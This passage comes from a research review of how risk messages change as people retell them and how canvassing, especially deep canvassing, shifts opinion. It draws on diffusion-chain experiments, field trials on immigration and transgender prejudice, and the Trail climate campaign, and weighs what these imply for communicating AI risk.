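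Health campaigns usually promote a specific action, such as going to a screening appointment, and a friend can help by offering to come along. People talking about AI risk have no equivalent action to encourage, so the average effect of conversation on health outcomes may not apply to AI risk.

### Risk messages in experimental chains

To study what people say in conversations, rather than how many they have, researchers use diffusion chains. As in the children's game of telephone, one person receives information and tells a second, who tells a third, and so on.

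*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used this method with triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was disputed. Only one participant had heard of triclosan, and even that person couldn't answer basic questions about it, so it was close to an emerging risk for this group. The researchers ran 15 chains averaging ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views, then talked to the second face to face for as long as they liked. The second then talked to the third, and so on down the chain.

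In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end of the chain, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. The chains also became less alike: on average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first telling, and 87% by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage.

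Alarming statements became rarer along the chain, but reassuring ones disappeared faster. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the original number of alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones remained at the tenth position. A message that began evenly balanced would by then be much shorter and about 69% alarming.

Whether listeners became more worried is less clear. Moussaïd and colleagues summarise the influence of a message in a simple model:

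new view = old view + 0.45 × (alarming share of the message − old view)

Views are scored from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). Someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80% alarming should move to 0.58. But the line fitted to participants' answers is 0.14 lower, which puts this person at 0.44. This difference may come from how the researchers measured views. They couldn't ask about triclosan beforehand because nobody knew what it was, so they asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics. The experiment therefore shows that more alarming messages left people more worried than less alarming ones did, but not that hearing about triclosan from others raised worry overall.

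People who saw more danger in triclosan tended to drop more of the reassuring statements when they passed the message on, though the correlation was modest (0.25). When the researchers simulated long chains of people who started with the same view, the message gradually came to match that view, whatever it had said originally. A neutral message became alarming if the group was worried and reassuring if it was not. In the same way, a warning about AI could turn into a joke as it passed among friends who found the idea silly.

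In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether this process depends on how much people dread the subject. They compared nuclear energy, which participants found more worrying, with food additives. Seven chains discussed each subject, with eight positions per chain. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Participants wrote messages online instead of talking.

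Across all positions, 74% of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the others. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, so this is weaker evidence about dread than it sounds. People who received a message that was 20 percentage points more negative tended to send one that was about 11 points more negative, after adjusting for their knowledge and initial worry.

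In this study, the researchers did ask about the same subject before and after. Perceived risk rose by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, about equally for both subjects. The retelling may have caused only part of this rise, because the average includes people who read the balanced articles themselves and no comparison group received information without a chain. People who knew more about the subject beforehand changed their minds less and passed on messages that were less negative.

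Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy by splitting each chain at the sixth position. One person there received only the latest message, while another also received the original articles. The articles cut the rate of distortion from 61% to 20% and prompted people to add more new statements, but did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements. With only seven chains per subject, the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, a campaign's correction may make retellings more accurate but not much less alarming.

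*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* used the triclosan articles again and found less amplification under acute stress.

### Political news at second hand

Political information also loses detail when people pass it on. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) followed information from official reports to news articles and then to messages that people wrote about those articles. In a second experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans read either a news article or one of these messages about it. Those who read a message learned significantly less.

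The exception was people who got the message from someone both knowledgeable and like-minded. They learned the same facts as people who read the article but formed different opinions about what those facts meant. So even a knowledgeable person can pass on a slant along with accurate facts. Opinion leaders play this role in the two-step flow, but a listener who knows little about AI may find it hard to tell whether a friend is knowledgeable or just confident.

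According to WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, a summary of Carlson's later book, information becomes sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes from the media to one person and then another, but also more likely to move people to act. A friend who leaves out the evidence but says "you should write to your representative about this" may prompt more letters than the original article did. This matters for AI risk because mass media alone may not lead people to act. *The Day After* made millions of people think about nuclear war but produced little political action.

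### The social amplification of risk

In 1988, long before the chain experiments, Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some hazards cause far more public concern than experts think they deserve, and others far less. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* describes individuals, groups and organisations as "amplification stations". Each one notices some features of an event, interprets them and sends a message to others, which can raise or lower concern. People's reactions can then cause further harm, such as higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions, well beyond any damage from the original hazard.

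The framework allows for both amplification and attenuation, so almost any result is compatible with it. To test it usefully, researchers have to predict in advance which will happen. Moussaïd and colleagues' simulations suggest one such prediction, that concern will move towards the group's existing view.

Binder, Scheufele and colleagues (2011), in *Interpersonal Amplification of Risk?*, examined the framework by surveying residents of places being considered for a new American biological research facility. The risk was local and unfamiliar, and residents could not see for themselves whether the facility would be safe. How often they discussed it and whether those discussions were favourable were both related to how they judged its risks and benefits, even after the researchers controlled for other sources of information. Discussion could therefore raise or lower perceived risk, depending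 on what people said.

This fits the chain experiments, but residents who already feared the laboratory may have sought out neighbours who felt the same. The chain experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided who talked to whom, but the participants were students and volunteers discussing a subject on request.

People sometimes pass on reassurance more readily than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players in a simulated emergency could send their neighbours signals meaning "safe" or "danger". Safe signals spread faster, even when they were false. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, this changed with experience. When a disaster was coming, false reassurance spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds.

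These results differ from the chain experiments partly because the tasks differed. Someone asked to describe a chemical has to say something about it, and its dangers are the most interesting part, whereas someone in a possible emergency can tell a friend that everything is fine. Talk about AI risk could resemble either task. A person retelling an article might keep the frightening parts, while a person whose friend is worried might offer reassurance without knowing whether it is justified. The first round of the game is probably a closer match than later rounds to a catastrophe that nobody has experienced, and nobody could learn from human extinction afterwards.

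### Reach and accuracy

Passing a message on can multiply its audience, but most of the people added hear a late version. Suppose that 1,000 people read the triclosan articles, each tells two others, and the retelling continues for three rounds without anyone hearing the story twice. The audience sizes are invented, and the shares of statements come from Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves, with the first telling set at 100%.

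| Telling | New people reached | Alarming statements left | Reassuring statements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 4,000 | 65% | 51% |
| Third | 8,000 | 51% | 35% |

The 1,000 readers become 15,000 people who have heard something about triclosan, but more than half of them know only the third telling.

A diffusion chain probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because each listener hears one version from one person and can't check it. In Odisha, where villagers could ask several neighbours and someone nearby had the printed rules, conversation was associated with better knowledge. Carlson's results also suggest that a well-informed person can pass on a message without losing the facts. The triclosan articles also contained far more detail than anyone could remember after one reading, and a single clear claim might survive longer.

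A warning about AI would be hard to reduce to such a claim without losing something important. "Some scientists think AI could kill everyone" is easy to repeat, but the reasons for thinking so, the range of estimates and the arguments against them are the sort of detail that was lost as people passed messages along the chains. A listener who asks why scientists think so needs a friend who can explain, or something to read.

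## Deep canvassing: the method and its field experiments

A campaign can send its own people to talk to strangers instead of relying on others to retell its message. Political campaigns do this at every election, so deep canvassing can be compared with many trials of ordinary canvassing.

### What ordinary canvassing achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 49 field experiments, 40 by other researchers and nine of their own, in which American campaigns tried to win votes by post, telephone, advertising or home visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most favourable reading of the figures.

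The eight earlier studies of personal contact were too imprecise to show whether it worked better. Kalla and Broockman ran new studies with a national canvassing organisation during elections in 2015 and 2016, which increased the statistical evidence about tenfold. With these included, phone calls and doorstep conversations in the last two months before an election moved votes by an average of 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

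The organisation's canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. Voters could reply, and the canvassers tailored the message to each voter's concerns, so these visits should have worked if those two features were enough to make a conversation persuasive.

The first of two exceptions was contact long before an election, which sometimes worked at first and then faded. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic candidate by about 6 points when measured soon afterwards. The effect had disappeared by election day, and repeating the same canvass in the autumn had no detectable effect.

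The other exception required a candidate with an unpopular position and a campaign that worked hard to identify the voters who would object to it. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes a case from Oregon's 2008 Senate election. A pro-choice organisation surveyed voters to find those who supported abortion rights, then wrote to tell them that the sitting senator did not. The mailing moved their votes by 3.9 points.

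Kalla and Broockman think most contact fails because, by the time an election is near, voters have already heard what a canvasser can tell them, and because most people choose by party label. If so, canvassing should work better when the ballot has no party labels, as in a referendum. Contact of all kinds did have an effect in ballot-measure campaigns, averaging 3.2 points (confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0).

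These ballot-measure trials also allow a rough comparison of mailings and conversations. Mailings about 12 measures moved votes by −0.3 to 2.8 points, while the more precise trials of visits or phone calls found effects of 2.3 to 6.5 points. But the campaigns and measures were different. The figures for mailings also include people who threw the letter away unread, whereas those for conversations generally cover only people the campaign reached.

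A new risk on which the parties have not taken sides is more like a ballot measure than a general election. The average effect of zero may therefore understate what an ordinary doorstep conversation about AI risk could do, though less so as Democrats and Republicans move apart on the subject.

A large French trial had a different result from the American ones. *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind* (Pons 2018) reports an experiment with François Hollande's 2012 presidential campaign, whose canvassers knocked on five million doors. Pons randomised whole precincts, the areas for which officials publish vote counts, so he could measure real votes instead of survey answers. J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France* reports a sample of 4,674 precincts and 5.02 million voters. The visits did not affect turnout, but they raised Hollande's vote share in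 the first round and accounted for a quarter of his winning margin in the second. The effect persisted in later elections.

The conversations usually lasted three to five minutes, and Pons told the American Economic Association that they seemed to have worked by persuading undecided people who already planned to vote. Perhaps France had more such voters than the United States, where most people follow their party. The result also includes any influence these voters had on neighbours in the same precinct. Whatever the reason, an ordinary short conversation can have a lasting effect under some conditions.

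### The steps of a deep canvass

In a deep canvass, the voter does most of the talking. Kalla and Broockman describe the script that canvassers used in a 2018 trial about unauthorised immigrants:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, confirms the voter's name, and asks for the voter's opinion of a policy and what the voter sees as the considerations on each side.
2. The canvasser listens with interest and does not criticise anything the voter says, however hostile it is to immigrants.
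3. The two exchange stories. The canvasser talks about an immigrant they know, or about their own life if they are an immigrant. The voter talks about any immigrants they know and about a time when someone showed them compassion when they really needed it.
4. The canvasser asks questions that prompt the voter to work out what the stories imply for the policy. Ideally, the voter says aloud something that contradicts the opinion they began with.
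5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains their own reasons for supporting the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

The canvassers chose the question about compassion after about six weeks of practice with voters outside the trial. They had also tried asking about a time the voter showed compassion to someone else, but felt this did less to help voters understand what unauthorised immigrants go through.

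The order of the steps reflects a theory about why people resist persuasion. Changing one's mind means admitting a mistake, and giving way to a stranger can feel like being manipulated. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs, but a story about somebody's neighbour is harder to argue with. Voters also have less reason to be defensive when the canvasser doesn't judge them. And if they reach the conclusion before the canvasser states it, they can change their minds without having lost an argument.

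Dave Fleischer, who founded the group that developed the method, told The Assembly, a North Carolina news site, that people remembered only what they themselves had said in the conversations and that the canvassers were nice.

### The fabricated study and the Miami experiment

The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after California voters approved Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in the state. In late 2014, Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, reported in *Science* that the method was unusually successful at changing views on same-sex marriage. Campaigners elsewhere copied the method, and funders moved money towards it.

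According to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then also graduate students, were preparing a similar trial in early 2015 when they noticed that parts of the article did not make sense. LaCour had fabricated much of the data. *Science* retracted the article on 28 May 2015 at Green's request. LaCour denied the accusations but could offer no proof, saying the original data no longer existed, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*.

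The fraud meant that nobody had yet properly tested whether deep canvassing worked. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) report their own trial in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and local campaigners feared a backlash. They invited 68,378 registered voters to a series of online surveys, and 1,825 completed the first one. They assigned half of these people to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. The 56 canvassers, 15 of whom were transgender, reached 501 of them.

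Following a script, the Miami canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, then encouraged them to use that memory to understand transgender people's experience. The researchers surveyed voters again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and 385 of the 501 answered the last survey.

People who had the conversation felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale, and the difference was still there after three months. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Registered Democrats and Republicans both became warmer towards transgender people, and canvassers who were not transgender also had an effect.

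The surveys at three days and three weeks showed no effect on support for the anti-discrimination law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the comparison group did not know what "transgender" meant and so did not connect the law with their feelings about the people it protected. They recorded this prediction in advance and added a definition to the question from the sixth week on. The canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive than the comparison group on a scale from −3 to +3. This finding is weaker than the one about feelings because the wording changed after two null results, but it is more credible than it would be if they had explained those results only afterwards.

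The same problem could easily arise with AI. If researchers ask about "loss of control" or "alignment" in a survey, they might find no effect because only the people who had the conversation know what the words mean.

In the sixth week, the researchers also showed each participant one of three television advertisements that opponents had used against similar laws elsewhere. Support fell in both groups, but the canvassed group remained 0.40 points more supportive than the other. By the third month, both groups had returned to their earlier levels of support, and the gap was 0.30 points. The effect of a ten-minute conversation therefore seems to have outlasted that of an advertisement on the same subject, in the same people. But everyone saw an advertisement, so the researchers had no comparison group that hadn't seen one. The gaps after the advertisement were also significant only on one-sided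 tests.

### Arguments, stories and video

The Miami trial could not show which part of the conversation mattered, because everyone in the treatment group had the same conversation. Kalla and Broockman varied the parts in three trials reported in 2020. In total, 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters in seven places. None of the local organisations had run this kind of canvass before.

In the immigration trial, canvassers worked in central Tennessee and two Californian counties from August to October 2018, just before the midterm elections. At the time, President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border. One group of voters had the full conversation. Another had a shorter version with the same arguments and corrections but no exchange of stories, which made it much like an ordinary canvass. The comparison group had a one-minute conversation about something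 else.

The full conversation raised support for policies that favour immigrants by 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after about four and a half months. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on policy views or prejudice.

The direct comparison between the two versions is slightly less conclusive. On average, the full conversation shifted views on policy by 0.06 standard deviations more than the short one and 0.09 more than the unrelated conversation. The arguments may therefore have had an effect of about 0.03, too small for the trial to detect. The full conversation also lasted 11 minutes on average and the short one only five, so the extra time might explain some of the difference. The researchers reply that longer conversations had done no better than shorter ones in an earlier trial.

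That trial took place in 2016 in Atlanta, Cleveland, Jacksonville and Scottsdale, and concerned transgender people. Canvassers in both treatment groups showed voters a video on a phone in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet and other customers stepped in. In one group, the canvasser and voter also exchanged stories of their own. In the other, they only watched and discussed the video, although 12% of voters told a story anyway.

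In the telephone trial, canvassers called people in the same four areas who lived outside the canvassed districts or whose households the door-to-door canvassers had not reached. The table gives the average effect across all follow-up surveys for everyone canvassers reached, including those who cut the conversation short.

| Conversation | Average length | Policy support (d) | Reduction in prejudice (d) | Last survey |
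|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, with stories | 11 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 | 4.5 months |
| Immigration, arguments only | 5 minutes | None detected | None detected | 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, video and personal stories | 10.5 minutes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video only | 7.7 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by telephone | 6.6 minutes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 month |

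Showing a video worked about as well as adding an exchange of personal stories, although the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. Voters watched the video with a canvasser who had asked for their opinion, listened without judging and discussed the story with them afterwards. None of these trials tested the video without the conversation, so they don't show whether broadcasting it to millions would change opinion. In Kalla and Broockman's other research, television advertisements on the same two subjects had almost no effect on opinion.

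Phone calls had about half the effect of visits. The telephone itself may not explain the gap, because people were not randomly assigned to calls or visits. The calls were also shorter and did not include a video.

The effects on transgender issues were roughly half as large as in Miami. Kalla and Broockman had expected this, because the Miami organisers had years of practice and the new groups had none. Effects often shrink when new organisations take up a promising method, and a campaign about AI risk would start with no experience.

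### How far to trust the results

About 70% of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation completed it, and 77% told a personal story. The averages in the table include people who did not take part fully, so they understate the effect on those who did.

Many people also dropped out of the surveys. In the immigration trial, 66% of those reached answered the one-week survey and 58% answered the last one. In the video trial, 53% answered the one-month survey. The researchers found no sign that the treatment and comparison groups lost different numbers or kinds of people.

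The participants may not be typical of voters. The researchers invited 217,600 voters to the immigration surveys, and 7,870, fewer than 4%, answered the first one. People who agree to a long series of university surveys may be unusually willing to listen to a stranger. Those who stayed in the study were somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than other voters, on the characteristics the researchers could check. Adjusting for these differences usually made the effects slightly larger, but the researchers could not adjust for patience or open-mindedness, which are not in the voter records.

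The changes did withstand some opposition. In both trials on transgender people, the researchers showed an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys, and the effect on later questions was essentially the same. The immigration results lasted through an election campaign in which the president argued the opposite, and held among both Republicans and independents.

The immigration trial is also the best evidence on how slowly these effects fade, since the trials on transgender people stopped after a month. If the decline from 0.11 to 0.08 were exponential, the half-life would be a little over nine months, compared with a few days for the political advertisements that Hill and colleagues studied. This estimate is very rough, because the effect was smaller after one month than after four and a half, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow no decline at all or a much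 faster one.

### Which stories matter

The original explanation for deep canvassing was that voters come to understand another group by recalling a similar experience of their own. The video trial had already cast doubt on this, since the method worked when few voters told such a story. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, then used three field studies and a survey experiment to separate three kinds of story:

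- Analogic perspective-taking: voters recall a time when something similar happened to them.
- Vicarious perspective-giving: voters tell the story of somebody they know in the group.
- Perspective-getting: voters hear about the experience of somebody in the group.

The effect was no weaker when canvassers did not ask voters for stories about themselves or people they knew. Conversations in which voters only heard about a group member's experience still durably reduced prejudice.

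The effect of deep canvassing has held up better than the explanations for it. The 2016 article emphasised taking another person's perspective, and the 2020 article emphasised exchanging stories without judgement. By 2023, hearing one person's story appeared to be enough. In these trials, researchers have not tested the stories without the patient listening, so how much the listening contributes remains unknown.

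### Abortion, prisons and a presidential election

Deep canvassing has also failed to change views at all. In 2015, volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center visited voters in neighbourhoods that had opposed abortion access in earlier ballots. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked voters to talk about mistakes they had made in their relationships. The canvassers reached about 450 people, whom researchers surveyed one and five weeks later. The researchers found no effect on views of abortion policy or on stigma towards women who had had abortions, and could rule out an improvement larger than about 0.05 standard deviations.

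One possible reason is that people had already made up their minds about abortion. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016), a commentary on the Miami trial, compares deep canvassing on transgender rights to "pushing at an open door". Opinion on that subject was already changing, whereas overall opinion on abortion had been steady for decades. Another possible reason is that the canvassers asked for the wrong kind of story. They asked voters to recall a mistake in a relationship, and the later trials found that voters didn't need to share a parallel experience of their own.

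The failure is reassuring about the other trials, because if people were merely telling researchers what a friendly canvasser would have liked to hear, they should have done so about abortion too.

Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes*, report a later trial in Los Angeles County, run with a community organisation that wanted fewer people in jail and more money for alternatives. Canvassers held more than 1,400 conversations with voters in mostly white neighbourhoods. Half of the treatment conversations discussed racism in the criminal justice system, and half did not mention race. A week later, both versions had raised support for reducing the jail population. Neither effect held up well after voters saw an opposing message, or after six months.

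It is unclear whether scripts work better when they mention race. In an earlier conference report on the experiment, *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, Brock-Petroshius (2024) found that only the version without race raised support for reducing the jail population after a week. Two months later, after voters had seen a message from the sheriff's department, only the version that discussed racism raised support. The journal article instead reports that both versions worked at first. Because the conclusion changes this much between reports of one experiment, the difference between the scripts is probably too small or too unstable to rely on.

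The weak resistance to a counter-message matters more here because it differs from the results of the trials on attitudes toward transgender people. On crime, the opposing message may be frightening and easy to recall. Opponents of a campaign about AI risk would instead have a hopeful message about cures and prosperity, and nobody has tested how well the effects of deep canvassing withstand such a message.

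Campaigners have also used the method to win votes. People's Action, a network of activist groups, reported that deep canvassing before the 2020 presidential election cut Donald Trump's margin by 3.1 points among the people it contacted. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so this equals about three switches per 200 people. The group also reported an 8.5-point effect among independent women, but the largest result among many subgroups is often a fluke. If the pattern in Kalla and Broockman's 49 experiments applied, an effect measured before election day could have faded by the time people voted.

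### People per hundred

If a yes-or-no question divides people evenly, the standard deviation of the answers is 0.5. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is then 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04, so four more people in every hundred reached would say yes. With a phone call, where the effect is 0.04 standard deviations, two more in every hundred would say yes.

In the immigration trial, about four more people per hundred strongly supported an average policy, but only about two more supported it at all (p = 0.058). Some of the effect therefore came from people who already leaned towards the policy and became surer of it. For a campaign that needs a majority, strengthening existing support is less useful than winning over opponents, although firm supporters may be more willing to act.

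Canvassers also have to find people at home. In the immigration trial, they reached 2,374 of the 7,870 people on their lists, or 30%. At that rate, the full conversation would produce about one more strong supporter for every hundred names on the list.

People's Action's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021-2023 Impact Report* (2023) counts 245,838 deep canvass conversations by organisations that took part in its training. If each had the same effect as a conversation in the immigration trial, about 5,000 to 10,000 more people would have come to support a typical policy or to support it strongly. That is a large effort for a change too small for any national poll to detect. Kalla and Broockman make the same point about their results, but add that campaigners may have little choice, because hardly any other method has been shown to change opinion for long. Automated canvassing could reach more people,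 and Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) have begun to test it in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*.

### From prejudice to a technological risk

Except for the trial on the presidential vote, the successful trials of deep canvassing all concerned people's views of a group or of a policy that affects a group. A person who hears how a restaurant manager treated a transgender woman learns something directly relevant to whether the law should protect her. A story is much weaker evidence about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. If an engineer described leaving a company over safety worries, a listener might find the engineer sincere and likeable but would still have to judge whether the worries were correct.

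Kalla and Broockman say it is an open question whether the method works on subjects for which personal stories are harder to find, such as climate change. Such stories are even harder to find for AI extinction risk, which has no victims yet. In the 2023 trials, the kind of story that worked by itself came from somebody who had lived through the problem. With AI, people have lived through only narrower harms, such as losing a job or falling for a cloned voice. For extinction risk, canvassers could instead ask voters about a parallel experience of their own, such as a time when they depended on a hospital's computers during an outage and could do nothing about it.

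The obstacle that deep canvassing removes may also be missing with AI. Many people have held their views about immigrants for years and would feel ashamed or defeated to give them up. Few would feel that way about giving up the belief that AI is safe, except perhaps those who work on it or own shares in it. A canvasser's patience might still help people ask questions. Villagers in Odisha held back questions for fear of looking ignorant, and people who are unsure what an AI system is may find it easier to ask a stranger who plainly isn't judging them.

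The failure of arguments in the immigration trial may not carry over to AI either. By October 2018, voters had heard the case for and against immigration many times, so canvassers who repeated it told them little. Most people have never heard anyone explain why some researchers expect advanced AI to be dangerous, so a plain explanation would give them new information. Ordinary canvassing has also changed minds in ballot-measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to follow. A useful trial would therefore randomly assign people to an explanation of AI risk, the same explanation with stories, or a conversation about something else, and survey them for several months. It should ask separately how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they want the government to do, because stories and arguments might affect these answers differently.

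## Conversations about climate change

Climate change is the closest well-studied case to AI risk. It is slow, politically disputed and, for most people, impersonal, so canvassers have few personal stories to tell about it. But scientists have measured warming for decades and largely agree on its cause, while experts' estimates of AI risk diverge. People have also had much longer to become set in their opinions about the climate.

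### The Trail campaign

Trail, a town in British Columbia, has the world's largest zinc smelter, which employs more than 1,400 people. An environmental group now called Neighbours United wanted the council to commit to 100% renewable energy by 2050, but many residents distrusted government and feared for their jobs. According to The Energy Mix, a news outlet, the group tested 60 scripts before one worked. Opening with climate change or renewable energy put people off, so canvassers said they had come to talk about pollution and waste, then asked what residents liked about living in Trail. Older residents remembered when pollution had stripped the nearby hills of vegetation and left local children with very high levels of lead in their blood.

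Memories like these made up for the shortage of climate stories, but they also changed the subject of the conversation. A resident could support renewable energy because of the lead and still doubt that humans are warming the planet, so the campaign tested support for a policy more than belief in a risk.

Neighbours United's *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* reports the results of canvassing in Trail from February 2020 to March 2022, and later in Cranbrook, where canvassers asked people to oppose tax breaks for oil and gas companies. The last three rows of the table are derived from the group's figures.

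| | Trail | Cranbrook |
|---|---|---|
| People spoken to | 1,181 | 661 |
| Complete conversations | 796 | 413 |
| People who moved towards support | 264 | 66 |
| Reported persuasion rate | 40.1% | 37.3% |
| People counted as able to move | about 658 | about 177 |
| Share of complete conversations that moved someone, at most | 33% | 16% |
| Share of everyone spoken to who moved | 22% | 10% |

Canvassers measured these shifts during the conversation. *Deep Canvassing* (2024), a one-page guide from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the usual procedure. The canvasser asks how strongly the person feels on a scale from 1 to 10, tells a story about someone affected by the issue, and asks for the number again. Neighbours United treated 7 to 10 as supportive and describes the people it persuaded as having moved from neutral to supportive. It then divided the number of people persuaded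 by the number who "could move significantly", which presumably leaves out firm supporters.

The results depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Trail and Cranbrook have similar persuasion rates, but canvassers moved 22% of everyone they spoke to in Trail and 10% in Cranbrook. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* reports that over 40% of citizens increased their support, and contrasts this with the 10% of conversations in which, according to Kalla, most canvasses influence opinion. As a share of everyone spoken to, Trail's result is just over twice that usual rate, and Cranbrook's matches it.

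Even the 22% isn't comparable with the effect in a randomised trial. A resident may give a higher second rating to please the canvasser, and people answer the same question a little differently each time. Suppose canvassers ask 100 undecided people for a rating twice without telling them a story, and 15 ratings go up while 15 go down by the same amount. Average opinion has not changed, but counting only the increases would give a persuasion rate of 15%. Neighbours United does not report how many people became less supportive.

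Kalla and Broockman, who used comparison groups to remove shifts like these, found about four more supporters for every hundred people reached. Neighbours United had no control group, as it acknowledges, so the true effect in Trail could be similar, larger, or close to zero. The ratings all come from the conversations, so nobody knows how long any change lasted.

The group tested whether people would act on their new views. In May 2023 it invited the residents it had canvassed in both towns to a community discussion, by email and by post with a handwritten note. Nine people came. Seven had rated their support at 9 or 10, and none had changed their minds during a conversation. With so few attendees, this is only weak evidence that persuaded residents were less likely to attend. If they had been as likely to attend as everyone else, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that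 none of them would be among the nine.

### What the council vote can show

On 25 April 2022, Trail's council voted unanimously to move municipal operations to 100% renewable energy by 2050, and told staff to develop a transition plan within 12 months (Trail Times' *Trail council green lights 100 per cent renewable energy transition*). Campaigners and journalists have credited the canvass with the decision.

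The canvass may have helped, but 12 other local governments in the region had already made the same pledge, beginning with the village of Slocan in 2017 (Kootenay Business' *These Kootenay local governments have voted for 100% renewable energy by 2050*). Golden's council had also voted unanimously, two months before Trail's. Future of Good describes the Trail campaign as the world's first deep canvass on an environmental issue, so the other councils apparently did not need one. Castlegar's council made the pledge in 2019, and one councillor there cited more than 1,100 local signatures as evidence that the community supported it (BC Climate Action Toolkit (2019)).

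Trail may have been harder to persuade because of its smelter, and The Energy Mix reports that an ordinary petition had made little progress there. But according to My Kootenay Now's *Trail asked to make 100% renewable pledge*, the group had never asked Trail's council for the pledge before, so the vote can't be compared with an earlier refusal. The concerns councillors raised were about cost, particularly the $1.25 million price of each electric bus.

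The canvass could also have influenced the council without changing anybody's mind. The group's director told councillors that almost 1,000 residents supported the pledge, though the group later reported that 506 people had added their names. Even if all 264 persuaded residents signed, the other 242 signers had not changed their views, and many of them probably supported the idea already. Finding and counting existing supporters may be enough to win a vote like this one. A campaign on AI policy could do the same wherever many people are already worried, without having a ten-minute conversation with each of them.

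### Controlled trials of climate conversations

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published randomised trial of deep canvassing on climate change. The closest is *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), in which research assistants read a script about the scientific consensus to Americans on their doorsteps. The conversations were brief and lacked the long listening and exchange of stories used in deep canvassing. With 158 participants, the trial could detect only large effects. If half were in each group, the standard error would be about 2/√158, or 0.16 standard deviations, twice the average effect of deep canvassing on immigration.

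Researchers have tested static messages about climate change much more thoroughly than conversations. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* compared ten well-known messages using the same outcomes. Most moved attitudes, concern and support for policy by 1 to 4 percentage points, about equally for Democrats and Republicans. None reliably increased donations, and the message that changed attitudes most, about the scientific consensus, reduced them. A deep canvass that won four extra supporters per hundred people would match the top of this range but cost far more. Its advantage would have to be a longer-lasting effect, so a climate trial most needs to measure how long the effect lasts.

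Conversations about climate change may not change people's views for long. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, describes deliberation forums in which people discussed future climate scenarios. Denial weakened for a time, but those interviewed a year later had returned to their original positions.

### Discussion with friends and family

People may learn more from repeated talks with people they know than from one visit by a stranger. For *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science* (2019), Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues surveyed 1,263 American adults in early 2015 and 905 of them again about seven months later. Participants said how often they discussed global warming with family and friends, and estimated the percentage of climate scientists who think human-caused warming is happening.

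People who talk more about warming may simply have known more to begin with. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each person's later estimate from both of their earlier answers. In simplified form:

later estimate = a × earlier estimate + b × earlier discussion

If b is above zero, then among people who started with the same estimate, those who talked more ended up with a higher one. The researchers also swapped the variables to test whether people with higher estimates went on to talk more. Both relationships held. One extra standard deviation of discussion predicted a rise of 0.080 standard deviations in the estimate (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.131), and one extra standard deviation in the estimate predicted a rise of 0.100 standard deviations in discussion (0.042 to 0.156).

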